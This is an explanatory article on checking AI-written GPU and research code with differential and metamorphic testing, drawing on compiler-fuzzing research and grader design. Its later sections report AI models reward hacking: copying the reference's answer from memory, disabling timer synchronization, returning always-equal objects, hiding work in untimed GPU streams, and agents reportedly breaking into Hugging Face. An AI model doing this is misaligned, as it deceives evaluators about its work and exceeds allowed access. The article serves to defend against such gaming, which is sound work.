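# Checking AI-written research code with metamorphic and differential testing

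## What a grader of optimized research code has to decide

Differential testing and metamorphic testing look for faults in a program without a list of correct answers. A differential test runs two programs that should agree on the same input and treats any disagreement as evidence of a bug. A metamorphic test runs one program on several related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Both techniques are decades old, and compiler testers in particular have relied on them. People now also use them to judge code that AI agents write, especially code meant only to run faster than existing code.

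Evaluations of automated AI research often ask an agent to speed up a slow program that the evaluator trusts, called the reference. The agent submits a faster version, the candidate. Another program, the grader, runs the candidate, checks whether it still computes the same thing and measures its speed, which counts only if the output is right. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, people working with one of two AI models had eight hours to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. Another example is the nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted four recent contributions to the speedrun credited to AI agents by April of that year.

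### KernelBench's basic check

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks of this kind. Each task starts from a workload in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. A hundred workloads are single operations such as a matrix multiplication, a hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are whole network architectures. The agent receives a class named Model and a function that generates random input arrays of a prescribed shape, and it must write a class named ModelNew that performs the same computation. Usually it replaces some of PyTorch's operations with its own GPU kernels, which are functions that many thousands of GPU threads run at once.

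The grader compiles the candidate, runs both classes on the same random inputs, compares the outputs and then times both. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* web page, the outputs must match on five sets of random inputs, all of one fixed shape, within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. The lab used only five sets to keep evaluation quick, and it set a generous tolerance so that agents could use lower precision or a different algorithm.

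The lab also chose to use a single shape, because it wanted cheap, specialized kernels, and kernels tuned for one shape can be much faster than general ones. A grader can only enforce the requirements that the task's designer wrote down, so a candidate that fails on every other shape is correct by KernelBench's rules, though it might be useless to someone whose batch size changes from day to day.

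The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct candidate and speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

With p = 0 this is just the share of correct candidates. With p = 1 it is the share that beat PyTorch.

### What a false accept costs

A grader can fail a correct candidate (a false reject) or pass an incorrect one (a false accept). False rejects waste good work and make agents look weaker than they are. False accepts tend to do more damage, because agents and evaluators both select for speed, and a program that skips part of the work is usually fast.

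METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which adapted KernelBench to measure progress toward automated AI research, shows how strong that selection can be. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts at each problem, and the score used the fastest one that passed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that the grader accepts, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. METR's attempts were not independent, which probably makes the problem worse, because the agent started each new attempt from an earlier one sampled according to speedup. Many later attempts could therefore build on a fast wrong program.

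METR took the geometric mean of the speedups, which limits the effect of a single false result. A bogus thousandfold speedup on one of its 219 tasks would raise the mean by only about 3%. Averaging doesn't give this protection when agents can exploit the same weakness on many tasks.

People can catch some of this afterwards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how, for its general suite of software tasks, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide each case. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

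That kind of review is feasible for the thousand or so runs in one of METR's evaluations. It is much harder to see how it would work in reinforcement learning, where a model produces programs in bulk and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The Stanford lab recommends kernel writing for this kind of training because the feedback is automatic. Each time the grader accepts wrong code, training rewards it, and if the same trick keeps working, the model learns to use it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

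The stakes have risen as agents have become more skilled. In early 2025 the best models that Ouyang and colleagues tested beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons in November of that year. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

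AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, and it lags on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Optimization is checkable, but only to the extent that the grader's check is good.

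### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes hand-labeled answers as the most natural oracle, but notes that labeling millions of them is too expensive. For numerical code, labeling by hand is often impossible, because no one can work out on paper what a deep network should return for a million random numbers.

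An optimization task is easier to grade because the reference supplies an answer for any input. Those answers aren't always exactly right, though, since the reference may have bugs and makes rounding errors too. In a contest like the nanogpt speedrun, contributors change the architecture and the optimizer, so the grader has only an accuracy target to check against, with no reference output to match.

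A small problem from KernelBench shows what each technique does. The task is to multiply a matrix B by a diagonal matrix, which has a vector A along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the same as multiplying each row of B by the corresponding entry of A. Several models used this shortcut to write kernels more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch's version.

Take A = (2, 3) and let B have the rows (1, 4) and (5, 6). The reference multiplies each row of B by the matching entry of A and returns the rows (2, 8) and (15, 18). A candidate that multiplies the columns by mistake returns the rows (2, 12) and (10, 18). A differential test compares the two results and finds two wrong entries. If the tester had picked A = (2, 2), the outputs would have agreed and the test would have missed the bug.

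A metamorphic test can find the same bug without the reference. It checks a metamorphic relation, which is a known link between the outputs of related inputs. Here, swapping the columns of B should swap the columns of the output and change nothing else. On the swapped matrix, the faulty candidate returns (8, 3) and (12, 15), but swapping the columns of its earlier output gives (12, 2) and (18, 10). The two results differ, so the relation fails and the candidate is wrong.

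Other relations do not detect this bug. For example, doubling B should double the output, and the faulty candidate's output also doubles. A program that returned only zeros would satisfy both relations.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. In Terragni's terms, the tester generates a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input and runs the program on both. The method is attractive because the expected relation between the two outputs, once written, can be used to check any number of generated inputs.

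A grader can still misjudge whether two outputs are "the same". When Terragni's group applied metamorphic testing to language models, they compared texts using a similarity score, and only about 62% of the 937 violations they checked by hand were real faults. Numerical code doesn't produce paraphrases, but rounding can make equivalent outputs differ slightly.

### GPUs and rounding

A GPU runs the same function, called a kernel, in many threads, each with its own index. In the Stanford lab's introductory example, which adds two vectors, thread i adds the two elements at position i and writes the sum to position i of the output. Threads come in blocks, here of 256, but the test vectors have only 128 elements, so a condition in the kernel stops the extra 128 threads from writing past the end of the array. Without that condition, all 128 sums could still be correct while the extra threads overwrote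 neighboring memory.

Inside a block, the hardware schedules threads in warps, which are groups of 32. Every thread can access global memory, which is large and comparatively slow. The threads of one block also share a small, fast memory that other blocks normally cannot access. A typical fast kernel copies data into this shared memory, works on it there and writes only the result back to global memory.

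If one thread needs a number that another thread in the block writes, the programmer puts a barrier between the write and the read. Each thread waits at the barrier until all the others in the block have reached it. Without the barrier there is a data race, meaning that two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. The result then depends on timing, so it may be right on all five of a grader's trial runs and wrong on a sixth.

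Correct kernels can also disagree, because computers round intermediate results, so the order of addition can change a sum. Standard single-precision numbers carry about seven decimal digits. Adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first should give −99,999,999, but single precision rounds this to −100,000,000, the nearest number it can hold. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1.

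A GPU sums a long array by giving each thread a share and then combining the partial sums. A candidate that divides the array differently from the reference adds the numbers in a different order, so its result will often differ in the last digits even when both are correct. A grader that required identical outputs would reject many correct kernels, so it needs a tolerance. PyTorch's standard comparison adds an absolute tolerance to a relative one. With KernelBench's settings, a candidate may return anything from 0.98 to 1.02 where the reference returns 1. This is very loose for some tasks. If the correct outputs all lie within 0.01 of zero, a candidate that returns only zeros will pass.

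### Three ways to be wrong

Wrong candidates get past graders for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some optimized code contains an unintentional bug. METR published its agent's best solution to a randomly chosen KernelBench problem, a kernel that finds the row with the smallest value in each column of a matrix. It ran 2.19 times as fast as the reference. A warp of 32 threads handles each column. Thread 0 examines rows 0, 32, 64 and so on, thread 1 examines rows 1, 33, 65 and so on, and the threads then compare their results. According to a comment in the code, the earliest row wins a tie.

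The code does not do that. Suppose the smallest value appears in both row 1 and row 32. Thread 0's candidate is row 32 and thread 1's is row 1. In a tie, the comparison keeps the entry from the lower-numbered thread, so the kernel returns 32. Five sets of random real numbers will almost never contain such a tie, but a matrix of small whole numbers would contain many.

Other candidates take a shortcut that works only on the tested inputs. One kind of task that METR removed from KernelBench computes relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when x is above 2 and zero otherwise. If no test input exceeds 2, a program that writes zeros without reading x passes. METR also dropped or repaired tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random seed to the next, because a candidate could store the answer. METR's filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks.

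Code that looks like a shortcut can be correct. Another of the removed tasks averages the output of softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a candidate that returns that constant is correct for every input, and the flaw is in the task.

The remaining route is to attack the grader, so that the candidate passes without computing the answer. METR found one solution that was far too fast to be real and removed it by hand. The candidate had probably requested new memory without filling it and received the block where the reference had just left the correct output. METR's account doesn't establish whether the model intended this, but the grader should reject the solution either way. Testing more inputs, or stranger ones, would not have exposed the problem, because the reference would have left the right answer to each in the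 same place.

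## How random testing found compiler bugs, and what carries over to grading

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and most compilers also optimize the code. Their output has to meet the same standard as an agent's candidate, which should run faster and still compute the same thing. Sometimes a compiler silently produces machine code that computes something else, which is called a miscompilation. For decades, testers have looked for miscompilations by generating random programs, a method called fuzzing. Much of what people know about differential testing comes from this work.

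### Comparing several compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers with random programs. A generator writes a random C program, several compilers translate it, and a script runs each version and compares what they print. If the results differ, or if one compiler crashes or never finishes, the tester has found a possible bug. Nobody has to work out what the program should have printed, so the method uses computing time in place of human effort.

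The quality of the random programs matters a lot. A compiler rejects a random string of characters almost at once, so the test rarely reaches the optimizer. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of quality, from random characters through grammatical C to programs that obey the rules of the language when they run and print enough output for differences to show. Many programs partway up this scale were wasted tests because they divided by zero and stopped.

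Two correct C compilers can disagree about a program because the language standard leaves the behavior of some operations undefined. For instance, the standard allows any result when the sum of two signed integers is too large to store. When two compilers disagreed, McKeeman's system generated the same program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if a check failed.

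*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs designed to avoid behavior that the C standard leaves open. The standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 more cases in which a compiler may choose among several options. As Csmith generates a program, it tracks where each pointer can point, discards statements that might break a rule and puts run-time checks around risky operations. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables. If the program prints different checksums when built with two compilers, at least one of them has a bug. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one.

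In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers for C. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. Even CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had bugs in the parts that the proof did not cover. After its developer extended the proof, about six CPU-years of testing found no more miscompiled programs.

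Shastry (2026), in *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler*, used the same approach on the main compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and found 25 miscompilations in a little over three years. To test the optimizer, Shastry's tool compiles each program with and without optimization and compares the two runs, much as a grader compares a reference and a candidate. Nearly two thirds of the bugs came from wrong optimizations, mostly rules that the compiler applied too broadly. In one case, the compiler had a shortcut for reading the last byte of any number, but also applied it to code that read any byte of the number 31. An agent's shortcut can go wrong in the same way when it is valid for only some inputs and the candidate uses it for all of them.

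### Changing code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) showed how to test a compiler without a second one to compare it with. Two programs are equivalent modulo a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in the set, even if they differ on other inputs.

Such pairs are easy to make. Orion, the tool by Le and colleagues, compiles a program without optimization, runs it on a chosen input, and records the output and which lines ran. Then it randomly deletes some of the lines that did not run. The new program must still produce the recorded output for that input. Orion compiles the new program at every optimization level, and if any output differs from the recorded one, the compiler has a bug.

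Here is a small program to try this on:

```c
int main(void) {
    int n, total = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        total += i * i;
        if (total > 100)
            n = n - 1;
    }
    printf("%d\n", total);
    return 0;
}
```

Given the input 3, the program adds 1, 4 and 9 and prints 14. The total never exceeds 100, so the line `n = n - 1` does not run, and Orion can replace it with an empty statement. The new program prints 385 for the input 10, while the original prints 204, but both must print 14 for the input 3.

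The deleted line never ran, but it affected compilation because a compiler has to produce code that works for every input. In the original program, the loop's limit can change while the loop is running. Without that line, the limit is fixed, so the compiler can apply new optimizations, such as replacing the whole loop with a formula for a sum of squares. If the compiler gets one of them wrong, the new program may print something other than 14.

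Le and colleagues found a GCC bug in much this way. Orion took a random program of 2,985 lines and deleted some statements from an inner loop that never ran. An expression in that loop now had the same value on every pass, so GCC moved it outside the loop, where it seemed to overflow. GCC then compiled a program that should have stopped immediately into one that looped forever.

The survey *Compiler Testing* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2018) classifies this method as metamorphic testing. The original program is the source input, the altered program is the follow-up input, and the relation is that both must give the same output on the chosen data.

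Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM in eleven months, and developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs. Of these, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes and 19 were performance problems, such as a compiler that hangs. All but four of the 195 reports came from altered Csmith programs, so the two methods work well together. UC Davis' *emi project* web page, which also counts the results of later tools, lists 1,602 bugs. Developers have fixed 1,007 of them.

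### Shrinking a failing test

A random program that exposes a bug may be thousands of lines long, but hardly any of those lines are needed to trigger it, so testers reduce the program before reporting the bug. McKeeman's reducer tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1. After each change it reran the test, keeping the change if the failure remained and undoing it otherwise. It stopped when a full round of attempts produced no further simplification. This typically cut a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

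If reduction deletes the line that gives a variable its value, the compilers may still disagree, but now for a legitimate reason. Le and colleagues therefore checked programs during reduction with compiler warnings, static analyzers and, where possible, CompCert. Large real programs were harder to reduce. Orion's variants of several open-source projects exposed many inconsistencies, but the team could reduce only one, a crash, enough to report it.

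The results suggest that small programs are enough to trigger most compiler bugs. Zhang, Sun and Su (2016), in *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing*, cite a study of GCC and LLVM bug reports in which the reduced programs averaged fewer than 30 lines. They started from small programs and tried every distinct way of arranging the variables in each one, and the GCC and LLVM developers confirmed 217 bugs. Yang and colleagues, however, found the most distinct crashes per day with random programs of about 81 kilobytes. These findings are compatible because a small pattern that triggers a bug has many chances to appear in a large program.

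Failing arrays can probably be reduced in a similar way. METR's minimum-finding kernel, which returns row 32 instead of row 1 when the two tie for the smallest value, would fail quickly on a large matrix of small whole numbers, but that matrix would be a poor bug report. A reducer could make the bug easy to guess by removing rows and columns and simplifying values until one column of 33 numbers remained, with zeros in rows 1 and 32 and ones everywhere else.

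### Compilers for GPUs

*Many-Core Compiler Fuzzing* (Lidbury, Lascu and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming GPUs and other parallel processors. Its generator, CLsmith, extends Csmith and must also avoid data races, because a random kernel with one can give different results under two correct compilers. CLsmith therefore generates kernels whose threads exchange data but whose output doesn't depend on timing.

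Orion's method also had to change. It deletes code that a given input doesn't reach, but many kernels have little or no such code, so Lidbury and colleagues inject some. They can put it behind a condition that is false in the test, as long as the compiler can't determine that in advance.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of device and compiler, including CPUs, GPUs and emulators. Microsoft Research's *Many-Core Compiler Fuzzing*, the abstract of a talk about the project, reports bugs in all 21, and in compilers from all the major device vendors. *Automatic test case reduction of randomly generated OpenCL kernels* (Pflanzer, Donaldson and colleagues, 2015) describes work on shrinking the failing kernels.

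For a grader, this means that a mismatch between the reference and the candidate does not prove that the agent made a mistake, because the compiler used for them could have caused it. CLsmith is a less direct guide to numerical kernels because, as Tang and colleagues point out, neither it nor Csmith tests floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in machine learning code.

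### Whether the bugs matter

Compiler developers have often complained that fuzzers find bugs no real program would trigger. McKeeman quotes the typical reply as "Nobody would do that".

Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this complaint in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*. They took 27 miscompilation bugs that fuzzers had found in LLVM's C compiler and developers had since fixed. For each bug, they compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix, and compared the results. Twelve of the 27 bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, usually in fewer than one function in a thousand. Only one bug made a package's own tests fail, those of the command shell zsh. A further run on the database SQLite produced one more failure, which turned out to be in SQLite's test code.

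The bugs found by random testing rarely did visible harm, but neither did bugs found in other ways. Marcozzi and colleagues ran the same analysis on ten bugs that users had reported and eight that a verification tool had found. Only four of these 18 changed any machine code, and one caused a test to fail. Packages' own tests can miss wrong results, but when the researchers inspected a sample of the changed code by hand, they found that the changes either made no difference or needed very unusual circumstances to cause an error.

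A grader can't ignore rare failures, because selecting for speed favors candidates that skip the work a rare input requires. Those versions of LLVM, by contrast, weren't chosen for having the bugs.

### Deep-learning libraries and compilers

Several groups have adapted fuzzing to PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's counterpart. A random call to a library function is usually invalid, for example because the array shapes don't fit together. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) presents FreeFuzz, which runs code from the libraries' documentation, their developers' tests and published models, and records the values passed to each function. It then varies those values to make new tests. FreeFuzz tested 1,158 functions and found 49 bugs, 38 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown.

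Counts like this don't show how many bugs a fuzzer missed. To study this, Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, collected real bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, installed the releases that contained them, ran three fuzzers and checked by hand which of the known bugs each fuzzer found.

| Fuzzer | Known PyTorch bugs found | Known TensorFlow bugs found |
|---|---|---|
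| FreeFuzz | 4.55% | 4.6% |
| DeepRel | 3.9% | 2% |
| DocTer | 0.7% | 7.3% |

These are low rates, and the ranking changes from one library to the other. The number of test cases doesn't explain the results. On PyTorch, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* counted 60,031 test cases from DeepRel and 46,003 from FreeFuzz, yet FreeFuzz found more bugs. The percentages don't carry over directly to graders, since a library has thousands of functions and many kinds of bugs, while a grader examines one computation and has a reference for it. Still, a tool can find dozens of new bugs while missing more than 90% of the known ones. A grader's developers could similarly overestimate how well it works if they counted only the bad candidates it caught.

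*TENSURE* (Mahathevan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests compilers for sparse arrays, which store only the nonzero entries. It generates a formula, rewrites it in ways that should not affect the result, such as reordering the factors or changing how an array is stored, and runs all the versions with the same compiler. The researchers decided against comparing different compilers because rounding differs between execution environments and would produce too many false alarms. Over 60% of the tests TENSURE generated for TACO, a well-known sparse compiler, led to a crash or a miscompilation.

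In one of the miscompilations, the code only had to multiply each row of a matrix by the matching entry of a vector and add up the rows. With the rows (0, 4, 0), (2, 8, 0) and (1, 0, 0) and the vector (0, 2, 5), the answer is (9, 16, 0). TACO's code was correct when it stored the output as an ordinary array, but when the output was sparse, it did not move its writing position back to the start before each new row. In this example, it would write 4, 16 and 0 for the second row, then put the third row's 5, 0 and 0 after them instead of adding them in.

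Production compilers for machine learning have such bugs too. Mahathevan and colleagues recount how Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to a miscompilation by the widely used compiler XLA.

### From compilers to candidates

Differential testing has always had uses beyond compilers. McKeeman suggested using it when a company replaces an old compiler with a new one, to flag every result that differs from the old one, whether or not the old one was correct. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google run two versions of a program on the same input. A grader does the same with a reference and a candidate, but its circumstances differ from a compiler tester's in several ways.

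Grading leaves less time to test each piece of software than compiler testing did. Yang and colleagues once ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, which kept 20 machines busy for a week and a half, or about 5,000 machine-hours. METR's kernel evaluation allows up to 300 attempts per task, so it could produce 65,700 candidates. Even a short test of one minute per candidate would take about 1,100 hours of GPU time in total.

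A small number of random tests will usually miss a rare failure. In that run, the newest version of GCC had a wrong-code rate of 0.0054%, or about one program in 18,500. If a candidate failed that rarely, five random inputs would expose it about once in 3,700 gradings. New AI-written code is probably much less reliable than GCC, so its failures should be easier to catch, but catching them can still take many tests. A candidate that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 10%, it passes five tests 59% of the time, and getting this below 1% takes 44 tests.

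McKeeman noted that a fuzzer keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it, and testers have to sort out the duplicates. A grader avoids this work because it needs only one genuine failure, so it can run its fastest tests first and stop as soon as a candidate fails.

However, that failure has to be genuine. In compiler testing, a mismatch is a lead for a person to investigate, and it did little harm that developers marked 35 of the 195 reports from Le and colleagues as duplicates. In grading, a mismatch usually decides the verdict, so each input must have a single right answer, as Csmith's test programs were designed to. If a task doesn't specify which row wins a tie, an input with ties can't show that a candidate is wrong. McKeeman's system threw out tests that crashed a comparison compiler. A grader can likewise drop inputs on which the reference fails, as long as the candidate's behavior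 doesn't affect which inputs it drops.

Floating-point output is harder to compare. Csmith's checksums work because its programs use only whole numbers, for which every correct compiler must give identical results. A checksum doesn't work when small differences are acceptable, because one changed digit can alter it completely. McKeeman's programs used floating-point numbers and printed only a few significant digits to hide rounding differences. Even this can fail, because two nearly equal numbers may round to different digits. A grader therefore has to keep the full arrays and compare them within a tolerance.

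A second implementation is most useful as an oracle when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They thought this was because different compilers use very different internal representations of programs. In contrast, they noted an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of one program often shared errors. A candidate is far from independent of the reference, because the agent has usually read the reference and may copy its bugs, and both programs may call the same library routines. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between GCC and LLVM.

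Coverage, the record of which lines a test run executes, is useful in both settings. Orion uses it to find code that it can safely change. A grader could use it to find branches of a candidate that no test has reached, such as a special case for one array shape, and then generate inputs that reach them. Code can also run but have no effect. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (Barany, 2017) reports that Csmith often generated functions of several hundred lines that compilers reduced to ten machine instructions, because most of the results were never used. Similarly, a large random array may test very little if the operation turns nearly all of it into zeros.

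The largest difference is that a compiler does not adapt to its tester. Yang and colleagues noted that the crash rate is "easy to game", since compiler writers could bring it to zero by removing error messages and always reporting success. Those writers had no reason to do this because they wanted working compilers, but an agent that earns its score by passing the grader may have a reason to game the grader.

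This changes how a grader should use two of the compiler testers' habits. They generate tests from a seed, a number that makes a random generator repeat the same sequence, so that they can replay any failure. For a compiler, it doesn't matter if the seed is public. A grader should draw its seed after the agent has submitted the candidate, keep it where the candidate's code cannot read it, and record it for replay. Compiler testers also send developers the reduced failing test. An agent can use such a test to fix the bug, but it can also add a special case for that one input, so the grader should test the next submission on fresh inputs as well as the old one.

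## Making sure the candidate did the work being compared

Matching outputs are evidence about a candidate only if the candidate had to compute its output. A simple grader doesn't ensure this, because it loads the candidate into the same Python process as the reference, the comparison and the timer. Python lets code read or replace almost anything in its process, so a candidate can copy the reference's answer, change the comparison so it always succeeds, or tamper with the timer.

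METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes evaluations in which OpenAI's model o3 did all three. When asked to write a fast GPU kernel, o3 submitted a program that searched the grader's variables for the correct answer and returned it. The program also disabled the call that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the grader compared it with.

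### How often agents cheat

METR ran o3 on HCAST, a general suite of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of the HCAST runs and about 30% of the RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that RE-Bench's rate was higher because the model could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different.

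Asking the model not to cheat made little difference. METR ran o3 on the fine-tuning task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results. The count was 16 with the original prompt and also 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 19 when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 14 when METR told it that the code would help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be chance.

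Newer models still do this. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an optimizing agent on NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 GPU problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as reward hacking. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

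According to Rogero, studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but the models' exploits have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to gain an advantage in an evaluation. Whoever runs a grader therefore has to block network access as well as protect the scoring code.

### KernelBench's exploits and the checks that answer them

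*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's notes on an updated version of the benchmark, lists the exploits its developers have seen most often. Each exploit passes a comparison of outputs, and each needs a different check.

| What the candidate does | Check that answers it |
|---|---|
| Computes nothing and returns memory that still holds the reference's output | Run the candidate before the reference |
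| Calls an existing library routine where the task demands a new kernel | Trace library calls and test whether the output depends on them |
| Includes a new kernel but gets the answer another way | Check that the kernel runs and that the output depends on it |
| Does its work where the timer doesn't measure it | Wait for all GPU work to finish before stopping the clock |

Simple rules do not catch every unused kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes hacks that appeared while a model was being trained on this kind of task. Some programs defined a kernel and never called it. Others called one and ignored its result, or computed the answer with PyTorch and used a custom kernel only to copy it. Searching the source code for a kernel would miss all of these. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted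 kernel running. This check catches a kernel that is never called, but not one that only copies the answer, because that kernel does run.

### Running and timing the candidate

A safer grader runs each candidate in a separate process that cannot open the reference's files, the expected outputs or the scoring code. The grader sends input arrays to this process, gets back plain numbers and builds its own output array from them. An object whose equality check always returns true cannot affect the comparison, because only its numbers reach the grader. Lin and colleagues run submissions to their benchmark in isolated processes.

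They also scan the source code for common exploits, as does the grader in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). That grader rejects code that alters timing functions or the reference, or that starts background threads. It also restores PyTorch's numerical settings before it times the reference, because candidates had changed them. One change lets a candidate run at lower precision, and another can slow the reference down.

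Next, the grader should run the candidate on every test input before it runs the reference on any of them, so that there is no correct answer in memory for the candidate to find. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a different solution, which keeps the reference's output in place until the comparison is over so that the GPU can't reuse that memory for the candidate. This prevents a candidate from passing by returning unfilled memory, whether by design or by accident. But the answer is still in memory, and a program like o3's could search for it.

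Running the candidate first is also risky if both programs share the input arrays. A candidate could overwrite its input with zeros and return zeros, and for many operations the reference would then return zeros too. The grader has to give the reference an untouched copy of the input.

Drawing the random seed after submission prevents the candidate from being submitted with stored answers, but the candidate can still save a result during grading. Timing usually takes many runs, and if they all use the same input, the candidate can compute the answer once and return the saved copy afterwards. Using a new input for each timed run prevents this. The grader should also check outputs from the timed runs, since a candidate might do the full computation only when it isn't being timed.

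GPU timing is easy to get wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. The CPU starts a kernel by placing it in a queue, called a stream, and then continues without waiting for the result. A timer stopped at that point measures only how long it took to queue the work. A GPU can have several streams, so waiting for one to finish may not be enough. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels by rewarding it for speed. The model learned to create extra streams that KernelBench's timer did not cover, which produced a measured 18-fold speedup even though the computation ran no faster.

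The grader must therefore wait for every stream on the device to finish before it stops the clock. It must also have the computed values by then, because a program can return an object that postpones the computation until something reads it. If the clock runs in the grader's own process, the candidate can't alter it, but the measured time includes communication between the two processes. Larger workloads make that overhead less important. KernelBench's developers enlarged many tasks for a similar reason, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task, after they found that dozens finished in microseconds and that the time taken to launch a kernel could dominate the result.

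Another option is to time a whole application. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from real changes to AI software, put each new kernel back into that software, and measured the resulting model's accuracy and the total delay. Work that a candidate moves outside its own kernel usually still adds to the total. But a real improvement to one small kernel may barely change the total, so this method is better for a final check than for scoring every attempt.

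### A physical speed limit

Some results are too fast to be real, and a short calculation can expose them. A GPU can do only so many arithmetic operations per second and move only so many bytes to and from its main memory. The running time must be at least

t_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU's peak rate is about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that reports less than 0.138 milliseconds can't have done this multiplication in the ordinary way.

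The count should include only work that every correct program has to do. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, for instance, a correct program can scale the rows instead of doing the full multiplication. At the same size and precision, this moves about 64 megabytes and takes about 0.02 milliseconds. A limit based on the reference's arithmetic would wrongly reject such a program. The model that Li, Sun and colleagues trained found this shortcut and gained a genuine 64-fold speedup.

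The limit for memory traffic may not apply when a test repeats the same input, because some of the data may still be in the GPU's cache, which is faster than main memory. Lin and colleagues clear the cache and fix the GPU's clock speed to make measurements comparable. They also score a candidate by how much of the gap between a baseline and the physical limit it closes.

A minimum runtime check catches only extreme cases. If the reference is slow, a candidate can skip half the work and still take longer than the minimum.

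### Correct output, own implementation, honest timing

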